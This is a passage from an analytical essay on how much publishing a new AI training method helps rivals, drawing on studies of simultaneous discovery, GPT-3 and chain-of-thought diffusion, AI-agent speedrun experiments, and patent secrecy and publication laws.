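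Kim and colleagues could not check all the candidate papers, so they read the 80 with more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 were independent discoveries, and another 30 came from authors who had spread one discovery over several papers. The 34 out of 80, or 42%, measures how well the search works, because Kim and colleagues had already selected the papers for looking like twins. It is not the share of important physics discoveries with more than one finder, and the Poisson model gives the same percentage only by coincidence.

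Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied the method to 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. The first pass gave 483,809 similar-looking pairs, but most looked similar only because the data were sparse. Huang then removed pairs with shared authors, pairs in which either paper had fewer than three citations from within the conference, and pairs that did not fit a recognised topic. This left 162 pairs, and only four of them had both papers on the same topic. Huang concluded that simultaneous discoveries are an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics.

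The comparison is less reliable than it sounds, partly because the two studies tested for independence differently. Kim and colleagues accepted a discovery as independent when the paper acknowledged its counterpart, often by citing it, while Huang accepted a pair only if neither paper cited the other. Two teams announced the discovery of the J/ψ particle on the same day in 1974, and this is one of the best-known cases in the physics study, but it would fail Huang's test because the two papers cite each other. Huang's search also misses any idea that one group sent to ICLR and another presented elsewhere or described on a company blog. The only same-topic pair that passed every check consists of a paper on how robots can judge whether objects will fit together and a benchmark for safe robot hands, and these don't seem to be the same idea.

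Huang suggests that AI has few simultaneous discoveries because researchers post preprints, papers made public before a journal or conference has accepted them. By the time of the conference, the second group has read the first group's preprint and cites it, so discoveries that would have been parallel become sequential. The citation doesn't show how much the preprint helped. The second group may not have had the idea until it read the preprint, in which case publication gave it something new. Or it may have been nearly finished and rewritten its paper as an extension of the first group's, in which case publication saved it only a few weeks.

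By contrast, *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) lists 14 features of neural-network design that were each invented between three and five times by different research groups. They include attention, by which a network gives more weight to the relevant parts of its input, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. Spiro also made a stricter count, which required the inventors to have no authors in common and to work on different applications, such as language and images. By that count, attention, normalisation and gating (which lets a network control how much information passes through) still had four separate origins each.

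The two studies seem to conflict because they count different things. Huang looked for pairs of papers from the same year that had much the same influence on later work, while Spiro looked for broad design principles that turned up at any time over a period of years. If five groups each normalised the numbers in a network with their own formula, Spiro would count five inventions and Huang would count no pairs. The studies also use different standards of independence. A computer-vision group may share no authors with a language group but still have got the idea from its papers. Spiro's catalogue includes only features invented at least three times, so, like Ogburn and Thomas's list, it can't show what share of all ideas are found several times.

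Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, help to reconcile the two. They used a language model to compare papers from four areas of AI research, all of which appeared between January and August 2026, with each paper's five closest neighbours. Depending on the area, 19–28% of papers addressed the same problem as at least one neighbour, but only 4–7% proposed the same approach. Some of the matching papers may have copied one another, so the share that reached the same approach independently is probably lower still. AI researchers therefore often work on the same problems but seldom publish the same solution within a few months of each other.

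How closely another group's idea must match the researcher's depends on what she is worried about. A rival that finds a different way to halve the cost of training already has most of what her post would have given it, unless the two methods can be combined. Looser matches can matter too. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cite GoogLeNet and VGG, two networks for recognising images, as somewhat similar work that two groups developed independently and in parallel. The designs were different, but either one would have shown the field that much deeper networks were worth building.

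### Discoveries that leave no trace

A loose definition makes rediscovery look more common than it is, but several other biases make it look rarer. For example, people drop work when somebody else publishes it first. Hill and Stein found that most scientists who lost a race to publish still published, and that their papers received only about 20% fewer citations than the winners'. However, those scientists had already finished their work. Someone who reads a rival's paper halfway through a project has more reason to abandon it, which leaves no second paper to count.

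Machine learning probably loses a lot of evidence in this way. Of the 24,900 rejected ICLR papers in Huang's sample, 71% never appeared on a preprint server or in another indexed publication. Karl and colleagues say that researchers seldom publish methods that fail to beat the best existing results, so other groups unknowingly try the same things again. This hides repeated failures and can also hide near misses. A group may have tried the researcher's method last year, set it up badly and moved on. That group already has the idea and would learn from her post that it works.

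Secrecy removes even more multiples from the record. Suppose every idea has exactly two finders, who each have a one in five chance of publishing, independently of each other. Both finders would publish in 4% of cases, only one in 32%, and neither in 64%. A historian who counts publications would see 36 of every 100 ideas, four of them with two finders, and would estimate that 11% of ideas are multiples, although in this example all of them are.

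So the actual rate of rediscovery in AI could be high even if the visible rate is low, especially for ideas that companies consider valuable enough to hide. The actual rate could also be low, since we wouldn't see an idea that only one laboratory had and kept secret either. The protein records are more informative because teams deposit their results before they know who has won, and there the rate was 2.9%.

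### AI systems as additional finders

The historical rates all describe discoveries made by people. If AI systems can now come up with research ideas by themselves, a rival may no longer need a person to have the right idea. It could run thousands of copies of a model and test the ideas they generate.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by giving AI agents a library of papers published up to the end of 2025 and asking them to write research proposals, over 90,000 in all. They then checked how many of the ideas in human papers from 2026 appeared among the proposals, and compared this with the rate at which the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents reached only 18% of that human rate. The agents were best at identifying the problems researchers would work on and worst at specifying what to do about them. Proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, matched the approach of fewer than 1%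 of the human papers in every area.

Adding more agents increased the match with human research only a little. When Zhong and colleagues made some groups of proposals up to 17 times larger, the match rose slowly and then levelled off. In the earlier model, a thousand copies of the same system would count as far fewer than a thousand independent groups, since they tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same ones.

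The agents did sometimes reproduce a capability idea closely. One of the 2026 papers was about models that contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. Loading experts that are not already in fast memory causes delays, so the paper's method retrains the component that chooses between them to prefer recently used ones. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, proposed essentially the same solution to this problem. The model came out in August 2026, so its training data may have included the paper. Across the whole experiment, though, the two models too old to have been trained on any of the 2026 papers matched more of them than the four newer models did.

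These results probably understate what a leading laboratory can do. None of the six models was among the strongest of its time, and the agents wrote proposals without running experiments. A laboratory that wants cheaper training can have its agents try thousands of variations and keep whatever lowers the cost, which doesn't require predicting what other researchers will publish. Better models might not score higher on this test. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but human reviewers rated its proposals lowest.

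AI systems have been far more impressive on problems that somebody has already stated precisely. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, and concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a table of numbers in much the same way as the determinant. The proofs show that, as the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent increases faster than any polynomial, whereas the number needed for the determinant does not.

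OpenAI and Anthropic released their proofs on the same day, which makes it doubtful that this was a case of independent rediscovery. If OpenAI's system had been working separately and was equally likely to finish on any day of the year, the chance of it finishing on the day of Anthropic's release would be one in 365. More likely, one release prompted the other, or both companies were responding to the same news. OpenAI might already have had a proof and published it when it saw that Anthropic had published first. It might have heard that a proof existed, or was close, and set its own system to work on the problem. Or it might have used Anthropic's proof.

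Only the first of these would be fully independent rediscovery. In the second, OpenAI's system would have found the proof by itself, but the company would have learned from the news where to look. Both proofs come with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. Preparing that version takes extra work, which makes it slightly more likely that OpenAI had its proof before that day, although an AI system may be able to do it in hours. Dated records of when each system first completed the argument would show which happened. Comparing the proofs would help less. If they rest on different central ideas, the systems probably worked separately, but similar proofs wouldn't show copying, because both systems had learned from the same mathematical literature.

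Publication dates have misled people about pairs of human discoveries too. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, discusses several such pairs from theoretical computer science. Two papers that introduced interactive proofs, in which one party convinces another by answering its questions, appeared at the same conference in 1985 and later shared a prize. But one of them had circulated since 1982, and people were praising it at a conference in Sweden in 1983. In another case, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell each found a way to get as close as one likes to the shortest route through a set of points on a plane, a problem that had been open for about twenty years. Mitchell's method came a few months after Arora's.

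If the proofs of VP ≠ VNP were independent, they followed the same pattern as Arora's and Mitchell's, with a long wait for the first solution and a very short one for the second. Nearly fifty years of failure would then have been a poor guide to how soon a second group would succeed, because both companies' systems had become more capable. The researcher's rivals may likewise be about to get models that can find her method, even if none of their staff has come near it. That is more plausible if the method answers a question they are already asking, with a result they can easily check, than if someone must first think of the question.

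## Do rivals gain most from the news, the method or the code?

News that a proof of VP ≠ VNP existed may have been enough to set OpenAI's system to work on one. The researcher's blog post could likewise announce only that she has halved the cost of training a language model. She could give her rivals much more by also explaining the method, releasing the code with all its settings, or letting anyone download a model she has trained this way.

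The news, the method and the code each spare a rival different work. A company that has heard only the news knows that the search is worthwhile, but it still has to search. If it has the method, it knows what to build, although getting a new method to work can take weeks of debugging. Working code removes most of the debugging, and a trained model also spares the company the computation needed to train one. Releasing the code reveals the method too, but releasing a trained model may not, because the numbers inside it don't show how the developer arrived at them.

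### What other laboratories learned from GPT-3

The most detailed evidence concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. In 2022, Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, investigated how other developers came to build similar models. OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-3's design and training, but not the code or the trained model. The design was already largely known, because GPT-3 was essentially a much larger GPT-2, with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead of 1.5 billion. Four months before announcing GPT-3, OpenAI had published its scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computation. But people had not known how much a model of GPT-3's size could do.

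Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of one to eighteen months. He began by estimating how early GPT-3 was. Extending five different trend lines through earlier models gave dates for a model with as much training computation that ranged from nine months to more than six years after GPT-3, with a weighted average of about 25 months. But the most ambitious models often used ten times as much computation as the trend predicted, and when Cottier allowed for that, GPT-3 was only two months early. Finally, a researcher who had trained large models told him that GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year sooner. Cottier gave these three estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

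0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then cut his estimate from eleven months to six because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had told him that GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising, and the top developers had been growing more interested in such models since 2018. He also widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning.

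The answer depends heavily on the weights, and swapping the first two raises it from eleven months to more than fifteen. In addition, the trend lines measure how far ahead of schedule OpenAI was, not how much sooner its rivals moved. OpenAI would have been just as early even if Google had ignored GPT-3.

More direct evidence is scarce. Nobody else announced a comparable model until the South Korean company Naver did, a year after GPT-3. Cottier infers that most rivals started work only after hearing of GPT-3, since building such a model took less than a year. But DeepMind trained a larger model, Gopher, in November and December 2020 and did not announce it for another year. So at least one rival had caught up within seven months of GPT-3, which announcement dates alone would not have shown.

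Geoffrey Irving, who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind was already scaling up its language models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier could not tell whether the push came from the paper, the excitement that followed it, or things DeepMind's staff had heard beforehand. People at different laboratories talk to one another, and news sometimes gets out well before a paper does. Eleven months before OpenAI announced DALL-E, its program for generating pictures, a journalist described a secret OpenAI project to train AI on images and text.

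The timing of GPT-3's release gives a little evidence about what caused the excitement. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 in a deliberately dry style, without its usual blog post. For the next six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July, when people with early access began posting demonstrations on Twitter of GPT-3 writing working computer code. The public clearly responded to the demonstrations and not to the paper. The search figures are much weaker evidence about language researchers at Google and DeepMind, who would surely have read the paper in May, however dry it was.

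According to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind were held back because they didn't realise how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with scale. They already had the chips and the engineers. Other developers mainly lacked computing power and, after that, engineering expertise. So the news was probably more useful to the two laboratories best placed to catch up than anything else OpenAI could have released.

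The researcher's news would have less of that effect, because every developer is already looking for cheaper training. However, they could try thousands of things, so it would help them to know that the saving came from, say, the optimiser, but a bare announcement would not include even that detail.

### Settings, code and trained models

Cottier also estimated how much time the rest of the GPT-3 project saved other developers, or would have saved them if OpenAI had released it. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, tried to reproduce GPT-3 on donated computing power, and Meta succeeded in reproducing it with OPT-175B.

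| What rivals could use | Did OpenAI release it? | Who would benefit | Time saved (best guess) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of GPT-3 | Yes | Google, DeepMind | 6 months | 1–18 months |
| Training settings | Yes | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |
| Training code | No | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Training code | No | Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Training data and the code to prepare it | No | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |

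The settings, or *hyperparameters*, include how large a step the optimiser takes each time it adjusts the network. Developers normally find good values by training many small models. An engineer at an AI company told Cottier that this search took perhaps 10% of the total computation, while Cottier's own guess was 35%. He gave the engineer's figure three times the weight of his own, for an average of 16%. He then halved this because developers without OpenAI's settings could have started from those of a similar model. The resulting saving was 8% of the computation needed to reproduce GPT-3, or about $440,000. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings because it couldn't afford to search for its own.

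Cottier estimated how much time OpenAI's code would have saved other groups by looking at how long each spent writing its own. EleutherAI worked on its code from December 2020 until it released a 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022, mostly with part-time volunteers. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B covers only about eleven weeks, so OpenAI's code could have saved Meta far less time. These are informed guesses about single projects, and there is no similar group that had OpenAI's code to compare them with.

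The table's figure of six months for news is for two of the richest laboratories in the field, while its figure of two months for code is for some volunteers, so the table doesn't show that news is worth three times as much as code. Cottier was 90% confident that code released a year or more late would speed up the leading developers by no more than a month, because they had their own. But he made an exception for code containing a large efficiency improvement that was new even to them, and the researcher's method would be such an improvement.

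Code also doesn't help much without the money and chips to run it. Several of the groups that followed OpenAI used Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's free software for training a language model across many chips. One graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2 claimed that a high school student could do it with Megatron and enough money. But developers of models like GPT-3 needed between one and ten million dollars for the computation, and EleutherAI never got enough chips to attempt a model the size of GPT-3.

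A better training method brought GPT-3's performance within EleutherAI's reach. In March 2022 DeepMind published its finding that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Cottier estimates that a model trained according to this finding could match GPT-3 with about 15 billion parameters, fewer than EleutherAI had just used. A cheaper training method would likewise help the researcher's students and small companies more than code for a method they couldn't afford to use.

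Mertens and colleagues compared language models and found that methods matter most for these smaller developers. Below the frontier, the computation that major developers needed for a fairly low score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell by a factor of 50. At the frontier, computing power accounts for 80–90% of performance, and the best model in the last period studied had used nearly 5,000 times as much computation as the best in the first. Halving the cost of training is a modest gain by comparison, but it would still be valuable to a laboratory about to spend a billion dollars on chips.

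Mertens and colleagues also found that companies get very uneven results from their own know-how. When the researchers adjusted for developer, release period and computation, models near the top of the range still used computation about 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Some of that difference arises because companies build models for different purposes or learn more between one model and the next. The rest suggests that teams with the same methods vary a good deal in how well they apply them, so a rival that reads a clear account of the researcher's method may still get much less out of it than she does.

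The trained models in Cottier's study seem to have mattered least. Meta began offering OPT-175B to researchers in May 2022, and the BigScience collaboration released a similar model, BLOOM, publicly soon after. Cottier guessed that the two releases would speed up progress on applications by about two weeks, and progress on more basic abilities hardly at all. But Google and DeepMind had better models by then. A company that released its best model on the day it finished training would help its rivals much more, since they could build on it directly or train their own models on its answers.

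### Chain-of-thought prompting

The step-by-step trick for GPT-3 was public for a long time, but few developers used it. Enthusiasts were discussing it in July 2020. According to *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the trick appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model.

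The academic papers came later. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a reading list on the subject, lists 2021 papers by Nye and colleagues on scratchpads and by Cobbe and colleagues on training models to solve mathematical word problems. In 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced the name "chain-of-thought prompting", and Kojima and colleagues reported that language models could reason in steps without being shown any examples. So at least a year and a half passed between the enthusiasts' discovery and the paper that made the trick famous.

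Some critics think this delay slowed AI down considerably, because models trained to use the trick were more impressive and more useful to customers, which brought in more investment. If they are right, publicising the trick in 2020 would have put the field ahead by a year or more.

Christiano offers another explanation for the delay: few people had access to GPT-3, and the trick didn't yet work very well. If that is right, a laboratory that had read about the trick in 2020 would have gained little until it had a better model, and by then someone on its staff would very likely have tried it. One could test this by running the prompts from the 2022 papers on the original GPT-3. If GPT-3 did nearly as well as the newer models, developers had missed something they could have used at once, but if it barely improved, they had lost almost nothing by waiting.

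Either way, the enthusiasts had published both the method and the news that it worked, and that wasn't enough. The papers added scores on standard tests, which a busy engineer at a large company can use to decide whether to work on the method or something else. Such scores are much harder to ignore than an anecdote on a gaming forum. The enthusiasts have since got some of the credit, for instance in a 2026 article by Reisner, which Gwern lists as "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning".

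Tools can also catch on before they really work. Christiano notes that this happened with LangChain and AutoGPT, two tools for building agents out of language models. He adds that people had independently developed these tools several times.

### From o1 to R1

In September 2024 OpenAI showed with its model o1 that writing long chains of reasoning before answering could make a model far better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. OpenAI disclosed this news and a bare outline of the method. It had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The results improved when OpenAI trained the model for longer or gave it more time to think. OpenAI withheld the algorithm and the training data, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning so that competitors couldn't train on the original.

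Rivals could already read about most of the ingredients. The earlier papers in Gwern's directory include *STaR* (2022), in which a model learned from its own successful reasoning, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which is about checking each step of a solution. After o1, other laboratories also knew that some combination of these ideas worked very well at a large scale.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, and Google released an experimental one in December. In January 2025, four months after o1, DeepSeek published R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The method was simpler than many people had expected. The model answered each problem several times, a program checked the final answers, and training strengthened the reasoning behind answers that scored better than the others. DeepSeek trained one version without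 any human examples of reasoning. The paper also described two more complicated approaches that had not worked, which saved other groups from trying them in the same way. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and several smaller models trained on R1's answers, but it didn't release the training data.

Google and DeepSeek both had working reasoning models before the R1 paper came out. For laboratories this capable, the news about o1 and the published research seem to have been enough to build one. We can't conclude that the news saved them much time, because both had done related research before September 2024 and might already have been close to a similar result.

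The R1 paper and the models that came with it probably made more difference to everyone else. Gwern's directory lists two papers from later in 2025, *Tina*, on very small reasoning models trained with a low-cost form of fine-tuning, and a study of how far reinforcement learning could get with a single training problem. Small teams could do such work because others had already paid for a capable model. R1 is a clear exception to Cottier's low estimate for trained models, and the obvious difference is that DeepSeek released it months behind the frontier, not two years.

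*How far behind are open models?* has since compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones on 17 tests. It found that the gap was smallest at about the time of R1. When it was written, open models were about four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

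Open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, according to an index of many tests compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives longer lags for some skills, with six to seven months for hacking and other cyber tasks and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The British government's AI safety institute estimated the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

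These figures don't measure how long an idea takes to spread. An open developer also needs time to buy chips, train the model and prepare its release, and it may reach the same score by a different route or by training on a closed model's answers. It could stay four months behind while lacking a dozen of its competitors' ideas, as long as it had found a dozen of its own. But the figures do limit how much the secrets can be worth as a whole. Open developers are somewhere between four and ten months behind, partly because leading companies publish much less about their methods than OpenAI did in 2020 and partly because open developers have less computing power.

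### An experiment with hints

In all these histories, several kinds of disclosure arrived close together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In an experiment, each kind can be provided separately. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, using AI agents in place of rival laboratories.

Zhao and colleagues took their tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. The optimiser Muon came out of this contest. For each of 19 records, the researchers gave an agent the code for the previous record and asked it to make the training faster. Some agents got no hint. Others got a description of the next record in one or more of three forms: ordinary prose, a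 short imitation of a research paper, or pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps but can't be run.

The score was the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered. If one record took ten minutes and the next took eight, an agent that cut the time to nine would score 50%. With four language models, five search methods, six combinations of hints and three repeats of each setup, there were 6,840 runs of about ten hours each.

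Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. OpenAI's o3-mini got the best results, and its scores for each search method are below.

| Hint given to o3-mini | Speed-up recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitation paper | 12–25% |
| Prose | 16–26% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| All three | 24–46% |

So the general idea helped o3-mini little without an exact list of steps. This is less clear for the other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with the paper as with the pseudocode, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did better with the paper. DeepSeek-R1 generally scored lower with a single hint than with none. Without a hint it often changed almost nothing, which did no harm, but when it tried to follow a hint, it tended to write code full of errors. With all three hints it reached 41% at best.

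Zhao and colleagues didn't test agents that were given the next record's code. But when they reran the human programs on their own machines, they got almost the same times, so an agent that simply ran the code would recover practically all of the speed-up. These agents would have gained more from going from a good description to working code than from all the earlier steps combined.

Descriptions helped even less when the agents had to build on their own earlier work. Starting from the original program and with every hint, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. A rival that relies on published descriptions might fall behind in the same way if each method builds on the one before and the rival never fully reproduces any of them.

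A good engineer would have done much better than these agents, and so would current models. The results may also overstate how well the agents did without hints, since some of the models could have seen the records during training. By early 2026 AI systems were setting records in the contest. *Aster* (2026) describes a system that cut the time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2 in eight attempts, and two earlier systems, Locus and Hiverge, had made improvements of 0.9% and 1.3%. Aster's gains came from using the chips' memory better and not repeating calculations, which is not comparable to inventing a new optimiser. Still, a system that can improve on the best existing program could probably implement somebody else's improvement from a clear description. As such systems spread, withholding the code while publishing the method will probably give less and less protection.

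### Ideas that nobody notices

A clear description has no effect if nobody reads it. In a discussion among alignment researchers, a theorist who works on abstraction proposed a "Nobody Cares" model of publication, in which most new ideas get so little attention that publishing them hardly matters. The theorist guessed that publishing 95% of the insights needed to build something would cut the average time until a stranger built it by about 10%, and that publishing all of them without a flashy demonstration would cut it by perhaps 20%. The theorist compared this to software, where hardly anyone uses a code library that is 95% complete, and few people will even find a complete one unless somebody demonstrates what it can do.

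These percentages are intuitions. If they are right, a quiet post would save the researcher's rivals about one month if they would otherwise have waited 4.8 months for her method, and nearly five months if they would have waited two years because everyone who found it kept it secret. Publicity would then account for most of the head start that seemed to come from publication.

The history of chain-of-thought prompting fits this quite well, as does the six-week silence after the GPT-3 paper. Muon is different because its inventors could point to a contest record that anyone could check. The researcher's post would also come with a demonstration of sorts, since engineers at a company with a large computing bill would tell one another about a result like "half the cost". She could hardly explain why the method was worth trying without giving that number.

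Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that the model is about the wrong readers. He worries about the few pioneers who work on the next big idea long before it arrives, rather than the many practitioners who follow whatever is popular. He compares the pioneers to someone who wants to build the first rocket while everybody else is excited about faster trains. This person needs better heat-resistant tiles, so they read the obscure literature on tiles and ignore the news about trains. Such people know what they are looking for and don't need a demonstration to recognise it. The theorist accepted much of this, and admitted that because there was so little technical work on abstraction, somebody looking for it could easily find the theorist's own.

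Which readers matter depends on the idea. A theoretical insight into how a very different kind of AI might work is useless to most developers today, and probably only Byrnes's pioneers would act on it. A cheaper way of training ordinary language models is useful to all developers. Keeping the training method obscure would delay its use more than keeping the theoretical insight obscure would, because so many of the developers who could benefit aren't specifically looking for it, though a few would find it anyway.

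Another participant in the discussion thought the "Nobody Cares" rule would fail just when it mattered. An alignment researcher who follows it publishes a series of harmless-looking results and keeps quiet only on reaching one that obviously makes AI more capable. By then, nearly everything needed for that last result is public, and a stranger may supply the missing piece. The theorist doubted that anyone would assemble the pieces, for the same reason that nobody uses an unfinished library. Both could be right about different fields, because results that only make sense together can sit unread for years, while people can use an optimiser that works by itself without combining it with other results.

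The model also depends on people ignoring most papers because they don't have time to read them, let alone try out what they describe. One participant pointed out that an AI system has time to look at everything a person writes. The participant was concerned about alignment research ending up in the training data of future models, but a company could also have AI agents go through years of neglected posts about training methods and test the ones that need little compute on small models. The better the agents were at picking out the researcher's method from all the others that don't work, the less she would gain by publishing quietly.

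## What have secrecy and disclosure changed in other fields?

Nobody has tested the effect of publishing new AI ideas by releasing a random half and keeping the rest secret. Economists have come closer to such a test in studies of patents, encyclopedia articles and a programming contest. Physicists, codebreakers and people who look for software flaws have also had to guess how soon others would find what they knew, and we can now check some of those guesses.

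### Publishing patents sooner

Before 2000, the US patent office kept each application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 then required it to publish new applications 18 months after filing, unless the applicant gave up patent protection abroad. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had argued in a letter to the Senate that the change would harm inventors and stifle new inventions. Johnson and Popp (2003), in *Forced Out of the Closet*, used older patents to predict that knowledge would spread faster. Their simulation showed a small gain in the short run and none in the long run, much as the head-start model implies for a one-off gain.

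Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) tested the new law's effect in *Patent Publication and Innovation*. They paired each of 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003 with an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so the new law changed only the American half of each pair. If the American patents gained citations relative to their European counterparts after the law came in, the quality of the inventions could not explain the gain.

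Other inventors cited the American patents 14.7% more often over the ten years after publication, and the first few citations arrived 25–29% sooner. Some of that speed-up is automatic, because nobody can cite an application they can't see. The laureates' fears did not come true, at least on these measures. Patenting rose by about 6%, and firms whose applications were published 16 months sooner than the average for firms in the sample raised their research spending by about 4%.

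Nearly identical inventions also became rarer, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues take this as a sign that inventors saw what others had done and stopped duplicating it. The researcher's post would likewise save her rivals from having to search for her method.

Hegde and colleagues first estimated that the law brought publication forward by about two years, then revised this to 1.5 years in the version they published in 2023. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, found that biomedical companies licensed inventions about ten months sooner under the law. Each year of earlier publication therefore brought licensing forward by roughly half a year. However, licensing is an unusually direct use of a patent, and the owner wants it to happen.

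These estimates probably understate the effect of disclosing an idea that nobody has seen. Even before the American law changed, the European office published every invention in the main comparison 18 months after filing. The law added a second publication where American inventors were most likely to look, so the study measures something between publishing an idea and publicising it. The effect was larger when Hegde and colleagues used Japanese twins, which few American inventors could read.

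An AI method would also spread more easily than a patented invention. Patent lawyers have reason to reveal as little as they can, and a competitor who understands the patent still needs permission to use the invention. The researcher would explain her method clearly, and any laboratory could try it right away.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25, to keep their inventions secret or face a fine or prison. The orders covered many technologies, including radar, codes and synthetic rubber. The office lifted nearly all of them together in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and a similar one from 1945 for only a few months.

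Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that accident of timing to test whether the gap between secret patents and ordinary ones of the same type and year depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. Simply comparing secret patents with others would be misleading, because secret inventions were more important than average. For applications from 1940 and 1941, a secrecy order added about two and a half years to the usual wait for a patent.

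Longer secrecy reduced follow-up work. Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940, which had been secret for longer, after allowing for the difference between ordinary patents from the same years. Gross found no such effect for firms inside the programme, which could ask for permission to show their inventions to suppliers. The difference came mainly from citations in patents that other inventors filed three or four years after the original, and it faded in later patents. Gross concludes that the field lost a generation of follow-up inventions but did not permanently forget the ideas.

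The firms themselves took longer to recover. Those that had received many orders in one area of technology were less likely to patent there again, even as late as 1960. The effect was strongest for small firms without a government customer. A company that can't publish, patent or sell its work may stop doing that work, so secrecy can slow a field even if every idea eventually comes out.

Gross also checked whether the inventions had stayed secret by tracking 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents. The words from secret patents were no more common than the rest in books and other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. If outsiders had been finding the same inventions, one might expect the words to have appeared in print earlier.

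That is weaker evidence against rediscovery than it looks, because anyone who found a secret invention and tried to patent it would probably have received an order too, and the military classified a great deal of other research. A rediscoverer might also have used a different word for it. In the earlier model's terms, the government had pushed *p*, the share of finders who publish, close to zero, whereas the researcher can keep only herself quiet.

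Citations are also an imperfect measure of follow-up work. Patent examiners added most of them in this period, so a citation shows that a later invention resembled an earlier one but doesn't establish that its inventor learned anything from it. The citation records also begin only in 1947.

### Publicity for knowledge that is already public

*Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) reports a randomised trial of something very close to publicising. Thompson and Hanley paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not cover. The topics came from textbooks and university courses, so none of the knowledge was new. In January 2015 Thompson and Hanley uploaded a random half of the articles, then measured how closely the wording of new chemistry papers matched the uploaded articles and the ones they had held back.

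The papers became slightly more similar to the uploaded articles. The average match was 1.48%, and the uploads raised it by 0.033 percentage points, or about a fiftieth. Thompson and Hanley calculate that each article still influenced around 250 papers to some extent, because so many people read Wikipedia. The change was clearest in the introductions, where authors describe their field, and less than half as large in the methods sections. Chemists seem to have changed what they said about the subject more than what they did in the laboratory. However, the trial covered papers that came out three to nine months after the upload, and many of their experiments must have been under way before it.

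Journal papers referenced in the uploaded articles went on to receive 91% more citations than those referenced in the articles that were not uploaded. But Thompson and Hanley had only 107 data points, and they could not distinguish the difference from chance when they used an ordinary linear regression. A parallel trial with 45 econometrics articles was uninformative because those articles got less than a thirtieth as many views.

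An older study reached a similar conclusion about newspapers. The sociologist David Phillips and his collaborators found that 1979 papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the *New York Times* covered received 73% more citations in their first year than other papers from the same issues, and stayed ahead for a decade (UCSD, 1991). In 1978, a strike had stopped the *Times* from selling copies for three months while its staff carried on choosing papers to write about. The papers they chose then did not get the same boost, which suggests that the difference wasn't simply due to journalists picking the best papers. This comparison must rest on few papers, though, because the strike was short.

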